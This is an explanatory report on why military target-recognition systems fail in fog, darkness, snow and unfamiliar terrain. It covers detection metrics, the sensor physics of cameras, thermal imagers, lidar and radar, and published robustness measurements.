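# Brittle machine perception on the battlefield: weather, unfamiliar conditions and misread human behaviour

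## What is brittle perception, and why does war expose it?

A perception system is the set of sensors and software that turns measurements of a scene into labelled objects, positions and tracks. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone footage, to keep a munition on its target and, in some weapons, to select what the weapon strikes. In newer systems, engineers fit a statistical model to example images rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like. These models can be brittle, meaning that they do very well on images similar to the examples but badly when the terrain, the light or the camera angle changes.

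*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes brittleness as a loss of performance, often rapid, in settings that the training data did not cover, including changes that a person would think irrelevant. Its example is a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy aviator, similarly wrote in a 2020 report that a brittle algorithm cannot adapt to conditions outside "a narrow set of assumptions". *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* cites her report in its account of a US Air Force recognition test in which accuracy was about 25 percent.

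Brittleness differs from ordinary error, malfunction and deception. Any detector makes some errors on familiar images, and commanders can plan around that error rate if testers have measured it. A brittle detector's error rate jumps on unfamiliar ones, so the measured rate is no longer a reliable guide. In a malfunction, such as a cracked lens or a crashed program, a part stops working as designed, whereas a brittle detector runs exactly as designed on a sharp image and still returns the wrong label. In deception, somebody causes the error on purpose. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes how researchers got a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85 mph by putting tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign.

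*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, classes all of these as "failure". Its list includes human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Brittleness belongs mostly under that last item, but the categories overlap in practice. For example, netting over a howitzer is meant to deceive, but it is also part of a howitzer's normal appearance in war.

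The errors can be strange as well as frequent. A machine-learning model returns whatever label is most probable given its training data, and Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue that its mistakes are therefore predictable in statistical terms and yet look nonsensical to people. Popular Science has an example from October 2020, when an executive of a military sensor company presented an algorithm that supposedly told military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video it marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. (One video is an anecdote, of course, and gives no error rate.)

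### From sensor to action

A drone looking for armoured vehicles may carry a camera, which records light, a thermal imager, which records heat, or a radar, which records the echoes of its own pulses. Each sensor produces an array of numbers. The detector, a piece of software, takes that array and returns boxes around objects, each with a label such as "tank" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the tank in the first frame and the tank in the thirtieth count as one object with a path and a speed. A decision rule then checks the result against a condition that a person wrote beforehand, such as a track labelled "tank" keeping a confidence above 0.8 for two seconds. If the condition is met, the drone sends an alert to a screen, corrects its flight path or detonates.

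Self-driving cars commonly use the same arrangement. The thesis *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) calls it mediated perception. The perception software builds a representation of the surroundings, and the planning and control software works from that representation. The later stages can't check it against the actual scene. If the detector has labelled a shed as a tank, the decision rule can work correctly and still produce the wrong action.

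A separate problem for the tracker is that targets disappear from view. When a soldier passes behind walls, vehicles, rocks or smoke and then reappears, the software must recognise him as the same man. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), which addresses this problem, found no public military video with severe occlusion to train or test on, and introduced its own dataset, built partly from synthetic footage.

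### How a detector learns, and what its score covers

People first draw boxes around objects in many images and label them. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. Developers hold back some labelled images to test the model afterwards. Training rewards only agreement with the labels. If every tank in the collection happens to stand on grass, then grass is as good a clue as a gun barrel. Nothing in the training favours the gun barrel, even though it would still be a useful clue in a desert and grass would not. Test images from the same collection will not expose this problem. A score of 95 percent is therefore a reliable estimate only for images like those in the test.

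Military image collections are often small, too. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 15 classes of military vehicle, with 24 training images per class and 432 test images, an average of about 29 per class. If a detector finds 26 of 29 vehicles of one class, its measured detection rate is about 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 74 to 96 percent, even if conditions stay the same.

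Repeated testing in one setting can even make a system less reliable elsewhere. Simmons-Edler's group imagines a weapon that engineers train on many kinds of landscape but validate only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the system more closely to the European test site, so it may underperform in the tropics even though its training data included tropical scenes.

### Recall, precision and mAP

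Testers usually judge whether a detector's box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box commonly counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. This is fairly lenient, since a box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side still scores 0.5.

With that rule, detection becomes counting. Suppose that a set of test images contains 100 armoured vehicles, and that the detector returns 90 boxes, of which 80 are correct. Recall is the share of the real vehicles that it found, 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of its boxes that were correct, 80 of 90, or 0.89. Both depend on how much confidence the developers demand before a box counts, as these invented figures show:

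| Confidence demanded | Boxes | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | 50 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| medium | 90 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| low | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

*Deep Learning and Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook on object detection, explains how to reduce such a table to a single number. For each class, precision is plotted against recall at every threshold, and the area under the curve is that class's average precision. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. Researchers often report mAP@0.50, which uses the lenient overlap rule, or the stricter mAP@0.50:0.95, which *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) defines as the average over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

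Because mAP is an average across classes, it can change little when a system fails badly on one of them. With 15 classes, the average precision for one can fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and the mAP will drop by only 0.04. The choice of classes matters as much. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) measures how well civilian datasets and models serve a military task, and merges cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one class, "vehicle", to make the comparison possible. This is a sensible way to test whether a system finds vehicles at all, but a high score would not show whether it can tell a bus from a tank.

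Suppose the same detector, still at the medium setting, operates somewhere unfamiliar. There are again 100 vehicles, but it returns only 50 boxes, 40 of them correct. Recall halves to 0.40, while precision falls only from 0.89 to 0.80. An operator who sees only the boxes would find four out of five correct and might well conclude that the detector was working properly, even though it had missed 60 vehicles.

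### When the data change

The general term for the cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, divides it into two main types. In covariate shift, if x is the image and y the correct label, P(x) differs between training and use while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, the correct label for a tank is still "tank" at night. The model still makes mistakes because it learned an approximation of P(y|x) that is good only where it had examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work after dark, when contrast and brightness are different.

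In concept shift, or semantic shift, the categories no longer fit, typically because something new appears. If a detector has 15 labels and none of them covers a tractor with welded armour, it must either miss the tractor or mislabel it.

A detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, can also fall when the mix of vehicles changes, even if the detector and the look of the vehicles stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of tanks and wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in a hundred as a tank. On a test range with 100 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, it will produce about 80 correct detections and one false one, a precision of 0.99. On a road with 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it will produce about 8 correct detections and 20 false ones, a precision of 0.29. A precision figure from a range full of targets therefore does not apply to a populated area,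 even in perfect weather.

### Why a battlefield is "unstructured"

Engineers call a setting structured when people have arranged it so that a machine encounters few unexpected conditions. In a factory, the lighting, parts and conveyor belt stay the same, and a fence keeps people out. A mapped road is less controlled but still has lane markings and signs. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts these consistent cues with the irregular, often ambiguous ground of open country, and notes that most driving datasets come from roads.

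War removes other regularities besides lane markings. Nobody controls the weather or the time of day, smoke and wreckage hide part of the scene, and vehicles may be burnt, missing a turret or fitted with improvised armour. People also change role, sometimes within seconds. Once a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, the law protects him from attack. Objects can change status too. If troops move into a school, it can become a military objective, which changes its correct label even though it looks the same from above.

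In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) argues that some failures of autonomous systems will be both inevitable and impossible to foresee in detail, because the systems need data that match those used in their development and testing, and conflict makes such data harder to collect. This argument is based on the nature of conflict and does not establish how large the losses are.

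Developers of driverless cars deal with brittle perception by collecting more data, but this is harder for a military. Cummings points out that a military may have a great deal of one kind of image, such as overhead drone footage, and very little of others. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) uses synthetic images because, it reports, many military scenes involve rare events or restricted equipment and public sources offer little variety. Test images can also be hard to find. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* uses 303 web images of camouflaged vehicles, and could find pictures of multi-spectral camouflage for only four of its seven classes. These images are mostly ground-level close-ups with the vehicle plainly visible, so they test whether a model can tell similar vehicles apart under netting but hardly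 test whether it would find them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses both a public set of 18 vehicle classes, mostly good photographs with the object in the middle, and 289 cropped frames from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The Ukrainian frames are much closer to real use, but three videos show few of the conditions found in a war.

### Decision support, terminal guidance and autonomous weapons

What a perception error does depends on what stands after the perception system.

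In decision support, a person reviews the system's output, as when an analyst checks the boxes that software draws around objects in drone video. Given time, the analyst can reject a false box. An object the software missed is much harder to catch because it has no box, so low recall is the more insidious fault. Holland Michel described such a case to Popular Science, in which a reconnaissance drone wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians, and the soldiers who act on the rating have no reason to doubt it and perhaps no time to check.

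With terminal guidance, a person has already chosen the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. Keeping track of the target matters more here than classifying it. Typically, the tracker loses the target, or switches to a neighbouring object after a puff of smoke, when the operator may no longer be able to intervene.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first issued in October 2025, defines autonomous weapons as those that, after activation, "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Because nobody checks the match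 before the strike, a false positive can itself be an attack, and the arithmetic of the 2,000 civilian vehicles applies directly to these weapons.

The US definition is close to this. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and could override it. The department classes terminal guidance as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator chose the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group but a model of tank is not, so a drone sent against a particular column is semi-autonomous, while one ordered to find any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous. The ICRC likewise excludes decision support and weapons that merely lock on to a pre-defined target. It counts mines as simple autonomous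 weapons, whereas the US directive does not cover them.

No definition of autonomous weapons has international agreement, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and the American ones depend on the operator's role rather than on how sophisticated the technology is, so calling a weapon autonomous doesn't indicate how brittle its perception is. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Under that definition, some software now treated as decision support would count as part of a weapon.

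Most autonomous weapons in service have so far been used in relatively easy conditions, among the most structured in war. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in. It also sees a trend towards looser limits on where such weapons may operate and what they may target.

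## What do fog, snow, dust, heat and darkness do to sensors?

Bad weather can stop a perception system from working in three ways, which accounts of drones failing in winter often don't distinguish. Fog weakens the signal that reaches the sensor. Snow cover on a clear day leaves the signal strong but changes how the target and its surroundings look. Ice on the propellers or a frozen battery stops the drone from flying at all. A second sensor may help in fog, and more varied training images may help with snow cover, but neither helps with ice on the propellers or a frozen battery.

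### Cameras in fog and darkness

A detector that uses camera images needs contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background divided by the brightness of the background. Fog droplets scatter some of the light from a vehicle away from the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, and this added light, called airlight, makes a dark vehicle look paler with distance until it matches the sky behind it.

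The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) publishes the standard definitions. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility* gives the law that Koschmieder established in 1924 for an object seen against the horizon:

C(d) = C0·exp(−βd)

In fog, a target's contrast at distance d is C = C0 exp(−βd), where C0 is its contrast from very close up and β, the extinction coefficient, measures how much light the fog removes per metre. Koschmieder assumed that people can just make out a contrast of 2 percent. Visibility V is then the distance at which a black object's contrast falls to that level, so exp(−βV) = 0.02 and V = 3.912/β. If visibility is 500 m, β is about 0.0078 per metre, and a target keeps about 46 percent of its contrast at 100 m, 14 percent at 250 m and 2 percent at 500 m.

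WMO's official measure, the meteorological optical range, uses a threshold of 5 percent instead of 2 percent, which makes visibility roughly 3/β. Some makers of synthetic fog images follow it. By that definition, the fog in the example has a visibility of about 380 m. Two test reports that both mention "500 m visibility" may therefore describe noticeably different fogs.

The law also overestimates contrast for a drone that looks down, because the background is then dark ground rather than bright sky. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) uses the more general formula I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where J is the brightness of a point in clear air, A is the brightness of the airlight and t = exp(−βd). The difference in brightness between vehicle and ground still shrinks by the factor t, but contrast is that difference divided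 by the brightness of the background, which the airlight increases. If the ground is a fifth as bright as the airlight, the contrast at 250 m drops to about 3 percent of its clear-air value, rather than the 14 percent the law predicts.

Software can stretch the contrast again, but it stretches the noise as well. In an 8-bit image with a background at brightness level 200, a contrast of 2 percent amounts to four levels. Small and distant targets are affected most, since they consist of a few pixels and some fine edges. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found that detection fell most steeply in light to moderate fog, so testing only in clear air and thick fog would not show where the decline begins. Rain, snow and blowing sand fit the formula less well, and WMO advises more care with visibility figures for them. Flakes and drops hide patches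 of the image, and those that land on the lens stay there.

In darkness, too little light reaches a camera, even in clear air. Random variation in the number of photons makes the image noisy, and with a hundredth of the light, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about a tenth. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves, including the whole scene if the camera is on a drone. Lidar and radar supply their own illumination, which an enemy can detect. *M2P2*, a dataset for off-road robots, addresses missions that require purely passive sensing in the dark. It uses thermal cameras and event cameras, which register changes in brightness at each pixel.

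### Thermal cameras and thermal crossover

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so they need no light. Most work in one of two wavelength bands, mid-wave (about 3 to 5 micrometres) or long-wave (about 7 to 14), because air absorbs comparatively little there. The target must differ from its background in temperature, or at least in emitted heat, to show up in the image.

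That difference can disappear because a steel hull warms in the morning and cools in the evening at a different rate from the soil around it, so their temperatures usually cross twice a day. Around those times the hull blends into the ground, which is called thermal crossover, although a running engine may still stand out. Crossover can also happen at other times, since sun-heated ground can match a person's temperature. *WiSARD* (2023), a dataset for wilderness search and rescue, includes a coastal scene with people on rocks, which hold heat longer than grass. A detector using only the thermal image missed the people completely, while one using the ordinary camera image found them with high confidence.

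Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, measured the effect of thermal crossover. They trained a common type of detector on long-wave thermal video of small drones and tested it on separate sequences from the same collection. It missed 37.7 percent of the drones without crossover and 65.3 percent of those with it. Crossover affected more than half of the drones in the dataset. Lenhard and her colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate temperature, because the affected drones may also have differed in size or background. *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which a detector mistook objects for people because they looked similar in thermal images.

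Water vapour absorbs infrared, so humid air weakens the thermal signal and shortens the imager's range even when the air looks clear. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) estimates recognition from the temperature difference that remains after this loss. If a vehicle is 4 °C warmer than its background and the air's attenuation coefficient is 0.5 per kilometre, the apparent difference at 2 km is 4·exp(−1), or about 1.5 °C. Distance also makes the vehicle's details appear finer, and the imager needs a larger temperature difference to resolve finer detail.

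At longer distances, a single pixel in a thermal image can also blend the temperatures of an object and its background. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) gives the example of a pixel in which an animal at 20 °C covers 30 percent of the area and ground at 5 °C covers the rest. The pixel would register about 10 °C.

Long-wave infrared passes through haze and thin fog better than visible light does, because particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter radiation weakly. Fog droplets range from 0.01 to 15 micrometres in radius, according to *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), and the larger ones are about the size of the thermal wavelengths. These larger droplets scatter and absorb infrared well, so a dense fog full of them blocks thermal cameras too. The best infrared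 band depends on the conditions and the range. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) recommends long-wave for smoke and airborne particles, but mid-wave for ranges of 10 km or more in most conditions.

Colour and thermal cameras both went blank in some recordings of real drives. *Beyond the Camera* (Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 short clips from drives in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. By the paper's contrast thresholds, the colour camera captured a visible scene in 285 clips and the thermal camera in 280. These counts cannot be used to rank the cameras, because each had a different threshold and 174 of the clips came from clear weather, but they are evidence against treating a thermal camera as a guaranteed backup.

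The camera's own processing can also cause failures. Thermal sensors typically measure in 12 to 16 bits, and the camera compresses this to 8 bits, often readjusting the scale for every frame. Lenhard and her colleagues show a detector losing a drone when the whole image's contrast abruptly changed, although the drone stayed visible in the following frames. On a battlefield, a fire or explosion entering the picture could plausibly trigger such a readjustment.

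### Lidar and false returns

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points with exact distances. The light crosses the fog twice. In the 500 m fog from the camera example, an echo from 250 m comes back with 2 percent of its clear-air strength, if the fog affects the laser about as strongly as visible light. A camera viewing a target against the sky at that distance would still get 14 percent of the target's contrast.

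Droplets, snowflakes and dust grains also reflect lidar pulses. Echoes from those close to the sensor can be stronger than the echo from a vehicle far behind them. If the lidar keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse, it then records a point in empty air and misses the vehicle. *SynthSoM* (2025) describes how, in rain and snow, points far from the lidar vanish and random false points appear near it. A detector therefore receives a target with missing points, and false points in front of it. Thick dust behind a moving truck can look like a solid surface.

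Fog and smoke harm lidar more than other weather does, according to the review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), because they block the beam and also reflect much of it. They can also be patchy. For *Fog-FWL* (2026), researchers used a machine to put fog between a lidar and its target vehicles, so that the fog affected only some of the rays. When the average echo from a vehicle fell below 40 percent of its clear-air strength, parts of the vehicle tended to disappear. Their lidar stores the full curve of returning light rather than single points, so software may be able to find a vehicle's weak echo behind the fog's strong one.

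### Radar: good range, little detail

Radar of the kind used in cars works at wavelengths of about 4 mm, more than a hundred times the width of the largest fog droplets, so the droplets barely disturb the wave. Fog also contains little water. *Impact of atmospheric impairments on mmWave based outdoor communication* (2018) gives a figure of about half a gram per cubic metre for heavy fog with 50 m visibility. Losses in fog are usually minor, though they grow with frequency. Dust grains are also small enough that they barely disturb the wave.

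Raindrops are millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength, so they absorb and scatter its signal much more than fog droplets do. Heavy rain shortens the radar's range and adds echoes of its own, and a film of water or wet snow on the radar's cover weakens the signal further. Simulated tests often leave these effects out. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) degrades the cameras and the lidar but not the radar, on the grounds that real recordings show stable radar detection in fog and rain and that there is no validated model of radar losses. That is reasonable for fog, but in a cloudburst or heavy sleet it would overstate the performance of any system that relies on radar.

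Radar's long wavelength limits it to coarse detail. The smallest angle an antenna can separate is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 4 mm wave and a 20 cm antenna, this is 0.02 radians, or 4 m at a distance of 200 m, so a van and a light armoured vehicle may each fill a single resolution cell. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) lists radar's low resolution as a limit on classifying objects. Radar can detect something large moving at 40 km/h through fog, but it gives much weaker evidence of what the object is.

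### A clear view of an unfamiliar scene

A detector can fail after a snowfall even if the air is clear and a dark tank has more contrast than it had against mud. The snow has covered the tank's upper surfaces, hidden its tracks and replaced the background that the model learned from. This is covariate shift, which the contrast law does not predict. Mud hides markings and edges. Wet asphalt is darker than dry asphalt and reflects lights and vehicles, and a low sun gives each vehicle a shadow several times its height. Rain can even out the temperatures of ground and vehicle, so that familiar warm patches disappear from the thermal image.

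A sharper camera won't solve any of these problems, and an operator may struggle to notice them because the picture on the screen looks excellent.

### When the drone itself stops working

Peter Lee, who studies the ethics of war at the University of Portsmouth, lists the limits of two drones used in Ukraine. The small DJI Mavic 3 works between −10 and 40 °C and in winds below about 12 metres per second. The larger, fixed-wing Shark works between −15 and 45 °C and in winds up to 20 metres per second, but only in dry conditions. Cold drains batteries faster, and ice makes propellers heavier and reduces the lift from wings. These problems affect flight rather than perception, so a drone that turns back because of them provides no evidence about its recognition software.

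When a processor gets too hot, it slows itself down, and the software analyses fewer frames per second. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves half a metre between frames at 30 frames per second, but 3 metres at five. The tracker then has to match objects across larger jumps, so a cooling failure can show up as a lost target.

### Combining sensors, and trusting the wrong one

Because fog, darkness and crossover affect the sensors differently, engineers combine them, which is called sensor fusion. If two sensors each miss 20 percent of targets independently, both will miss the same target only 4 percent of the time. Fusion also allows cross-checks. One system in the radar review compares the lidar's points with the radar's and switches to radar when they no longer match. Its developers simulated dense smoke by deleting lidar scans. In that test, radar and lidar together estimated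 the vehicle's movement better than lidar alone, which drifted badly.

The 4 percent figure assumes that the two sensors miss independently, and weather undermines that assumption. If sleet causes both to miss, the combined miss rate can stay close to 20 percent. Fusion software also has to set how much weight each sensor gets, which is another weakness.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, measured both problems on K-Radar, a dataset of real drives recorded with camera, lidar and 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, bearing and speed. They added a camera to two existing lidar-radar systems, L4DR and 3D-LRF, either by training everything together or by using a map of which parts of the image to trust. The scores are average precision for detecting ordinary cars in a bird's-eye view, from 0 to 100. "Blocked" means that snow, rain or fog obscured the camera's view.

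| System | Sensors | Clear view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L4DR | lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR | camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR | camera added, with reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF | lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF | camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF | camera added, with reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

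The camera helped when its view was clear, but when the view was fully blocked it lowered the scores, by 13.4 points for 3D-LRF, because the software had not learned to ignore images that carried no useful information. The reliability map recovered most of the loss, but only because Park and colleagues trained it on labels stating how obscured each image was. When the software had to learn how to weight each image region without these labels, L4DR scored 76.4 over all conditions, compared with 78.6 with no weighting.

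The lidar and radar also did worse in the drives where the camera was blind. L4DR without a camera scored 76.8 in normal conditions, 59.3 in sleet and 53.8 in heavy snow, which fits Park and colleagues' observation that severe weather reduces the returns of both sensors together. But scores for different types of weather aren't directly comparable. The same system scored 89.7 in fog, and since fog doesn't improve lidar, the foggy drives must have been easier in other respects. Comparing systems within a column of the table is safer, because they all faced the same scenes.

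Chowdhury and colleagues found a related problem in a model that predicts the next two seconds of colour, thermal and lidar data together. They blanked one sensor at a time and measured how much the predictions for the others worsened. Within a given kind of weather, the model did not rely more on a sensor when that sensor's measured quality was higher.

All of these measurements come from cars, which can carry several sensors and a large computer. Small attack drones often have a single camera, sometimes a thermal one, and little weight, power or money to spare for more. If fog or thermal crossover hides the target from that camera, the drone has no second sensor to check against.

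## How much accuracy do recognition systems lose in bad weather and unfamiliar terrain?

The most widely quoted military figures come from Project Maven, a programme the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to detect objects automatically in drone video and satellite images. According to press reports in 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent or below in snow. York's Kyiv Independent article *NYT* (2024) credits the figures to Bloomberg.

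Air Force Times repeated the figures in 2026 with a different meaning, applying the 60 and 84 percent to objects in general and the rate below 30 percent to bad weather or poor visibility of any kind. Neither article describes how many images the test used, which sensor took them, or whether "snow" means falling flakes or a white landscape. It is also unclear whether the soldiers did worse in snow, so the figures don't show how far the software trails people in winter. The phrase "correctly identify" is ambiguous as well. If it means recall, the software finds about 30 of every 100 tanks in snow. If it means the share of labels that were right, the number of missed tanks is unknown.

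The software has changed since. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says its algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in the early weeks of the war. She says US staff therefore gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop Maven, and reports that soldiers there noticed the algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. Neither source gives accuracy figures from before or after these changes. The 2024 figures are therefore a credible sign that snow badly reduced Maven's accuracy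 at some point, but a poor estimate of its accuracy now.

### Drones in ten levels of fog

Civilian researchers publish their methods, so their measurements are easier to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* added artificial fog at ten strengths to videos of small drones filmed from the ground. The drones and their positions stay the same, so only the fog can explain a change in the score. The study compared two detectors of the same design, one trained only on clear images and the other on an equal mix of clear and foggy images. The scores given here are averages over three training runs of each detector, measured as mAP@0.50:0.95, the stricter of the two common scores.

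| Fog setting | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 (lightest) | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.365 |
| 0.14 (thickest) | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The first detector lost a third of its score in the lightest fog and 96 percent in the thickest. Most of the loss came from missed drones. Recall fell from 0.92 in clear air to 0.38 at the third fog level, but the boxes the detector still drew overlapped the drones about as well as before.

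Fog training helped at every level of fog, though neither detector was much use in the thickest. In clear weather, it lowered the score by 9.1 percent, recall from 0.919 to 0.896, and precision from 0.971 to 0.946. That seems worthwhile for a site that often has fog, but not for a desert.

The fog settings use the symbol β but are not extinction coefficients per metre, because the fog program has no information about how far away anything in the picture is. It treats the centre of the image as the most distant part and puts the thickest fog there. Most of the drones are also in the centre, because the camera operators were following them. When the researchers spread the fog evenly, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.492 at the lightest setting and 0.114 at the thickest. Its score still fell steeply at first, but in the thickest fog it was five times as high as when the fog was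 concentrated in the centre. The numbers in the table therefore depend heavily on how the program draws the fog.

Because of the same shortcut, the results don't show whether fog affects detection of small, distant drones most, as the physics of fog would suggest. Scores fell by 96.0 percent for small drones and 97.5 percent for large ones, but in real fog a distant drone would have more fog in front of it.

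Pouladi and colleagues handled distance better by using a second program to estimate the depth of each part of the image before adding fog. They then ran a tracker on the output of their detectors. The usual tracking score, MOTA, is calculated by dividing the number of errors (missed objects, false boxes and confused identities) by the number of times a real object appears, then subtracting the result from 1. In one sample video, a small detector trained on clear images scored 1.00 in clear air, 0.27 in moderate fog and 0.00 in thick fog. A tracker that reports nothing scores zero, and once the detector stopped finding the drone, the tracker had no boxes to link.

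### Rain, smoke, dust and darkness

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors of very different design that search for missing people in drone photographs. The task is close to a military one because the targets are small figures seen from above. They simulated nine conditions, each at three strengths, on images from two collections, SARD, which shows staged rescues filmed from fairly low altitude, and HERIDAL, which contains high-altitude photographs of wilderness. They set each detector's confidence threshold once, on clear images, as an operator would before a mission. The work is a preprint by two authors at a high school, but they have released their code and every result, so others can check it.

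These are the recall figures for one of the three, YOLOv11, with the conditions at full strength:

| Condition | SARD | HERIDAL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clear | 0.891 | 0.769 |
| glare from water | 0.666 | 0.653 |
| smoke | 0.391 | 0.407 |
| dust | 0.058 | 0.104 |
| rain | 0.855 | 0.056 |
| motion blur | 0.478 | 0.003 |
| low light | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On SARD, each of the three detectors lost at most about 11 percent of its recall in rain but all of it in low light. The low-light images had about 1/22 of the original light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to a dim dusk. mAP, which covers all thresholds, also fell to 0.01 or less, so the choice of threshold does not explain the loss.

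Part of the loss may be unavoidable, since a dark image contains less information. But the detectors also seem to miss some of the information that remains. At the mildest low-light setting, which keeps a third of the original light, one detector still found 45 percent of the people in the HERIDAL pictures, while another found nobody in the same pictures.

A single figure for the effect of rain can mislead, because simulated rain was nearly harmless on SARD but removed almost all recall on HERIDAL. The likely reason is that the program scales rain streaks and blur to the size of the image. HERIDAL images are about six times as wide as SARD images, yet most people in both collections are between 32 and 96 pixels in size. At full strength, the motion blur smears each point over 100 pixels on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, so a person on HERIDAL may be smeared over more than their own length. Vinaykumar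 and Kamasani did not test this explanation. Other researchers' simulated rain had effects in between. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* compares its results with those of Munir and colleagues, who found that torrential rain halved a drone detector's mAP, from 95.6 to 47.9.

Smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the images almost equally, but on SARD the detector kept 39 percent recall in smoke and 6 percent in dust. So the contrast law can predict how faint a target will look, but not whether a detector will find it. The dust differed from the smoke in colour and grain, and nobody has yet tested which difference mattered.

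Most of the conditions mainly caused detectors to miss people. Glare also caused many false detections. It raised one detector's false boxes on the SARD dataset from 33 to 655 and lowered its precision from 0.97 to 0.51.

None of these tests includes snow, for which the evidence is thinner and consists partly of single pictures. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching in adverse scenes*, compared methods for finding cars, trucks and buses in hazy drone images, and show the results for one real scene with snow and fog. Every method shown missed the buses. Chen and colleagues attribute this to snow on the vehicles, which made them look unlike anything the detectors had learned. This explanation is plausible and fits the Maven figure, but one scene is not enough to estimate a miss rate.

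### Unfamiliar ground

A change of terrain can reduce accuracy as much as a change of weather. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines. People there walked in front of thick green jungle, but the training images had shown dusty yellow ground. The review does not define success, and the figures are second-hand, so they need the same caution as the snow figure. The comparison is still useful because people look much the same in both countries and no fog hid them. The algorithms also did badly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

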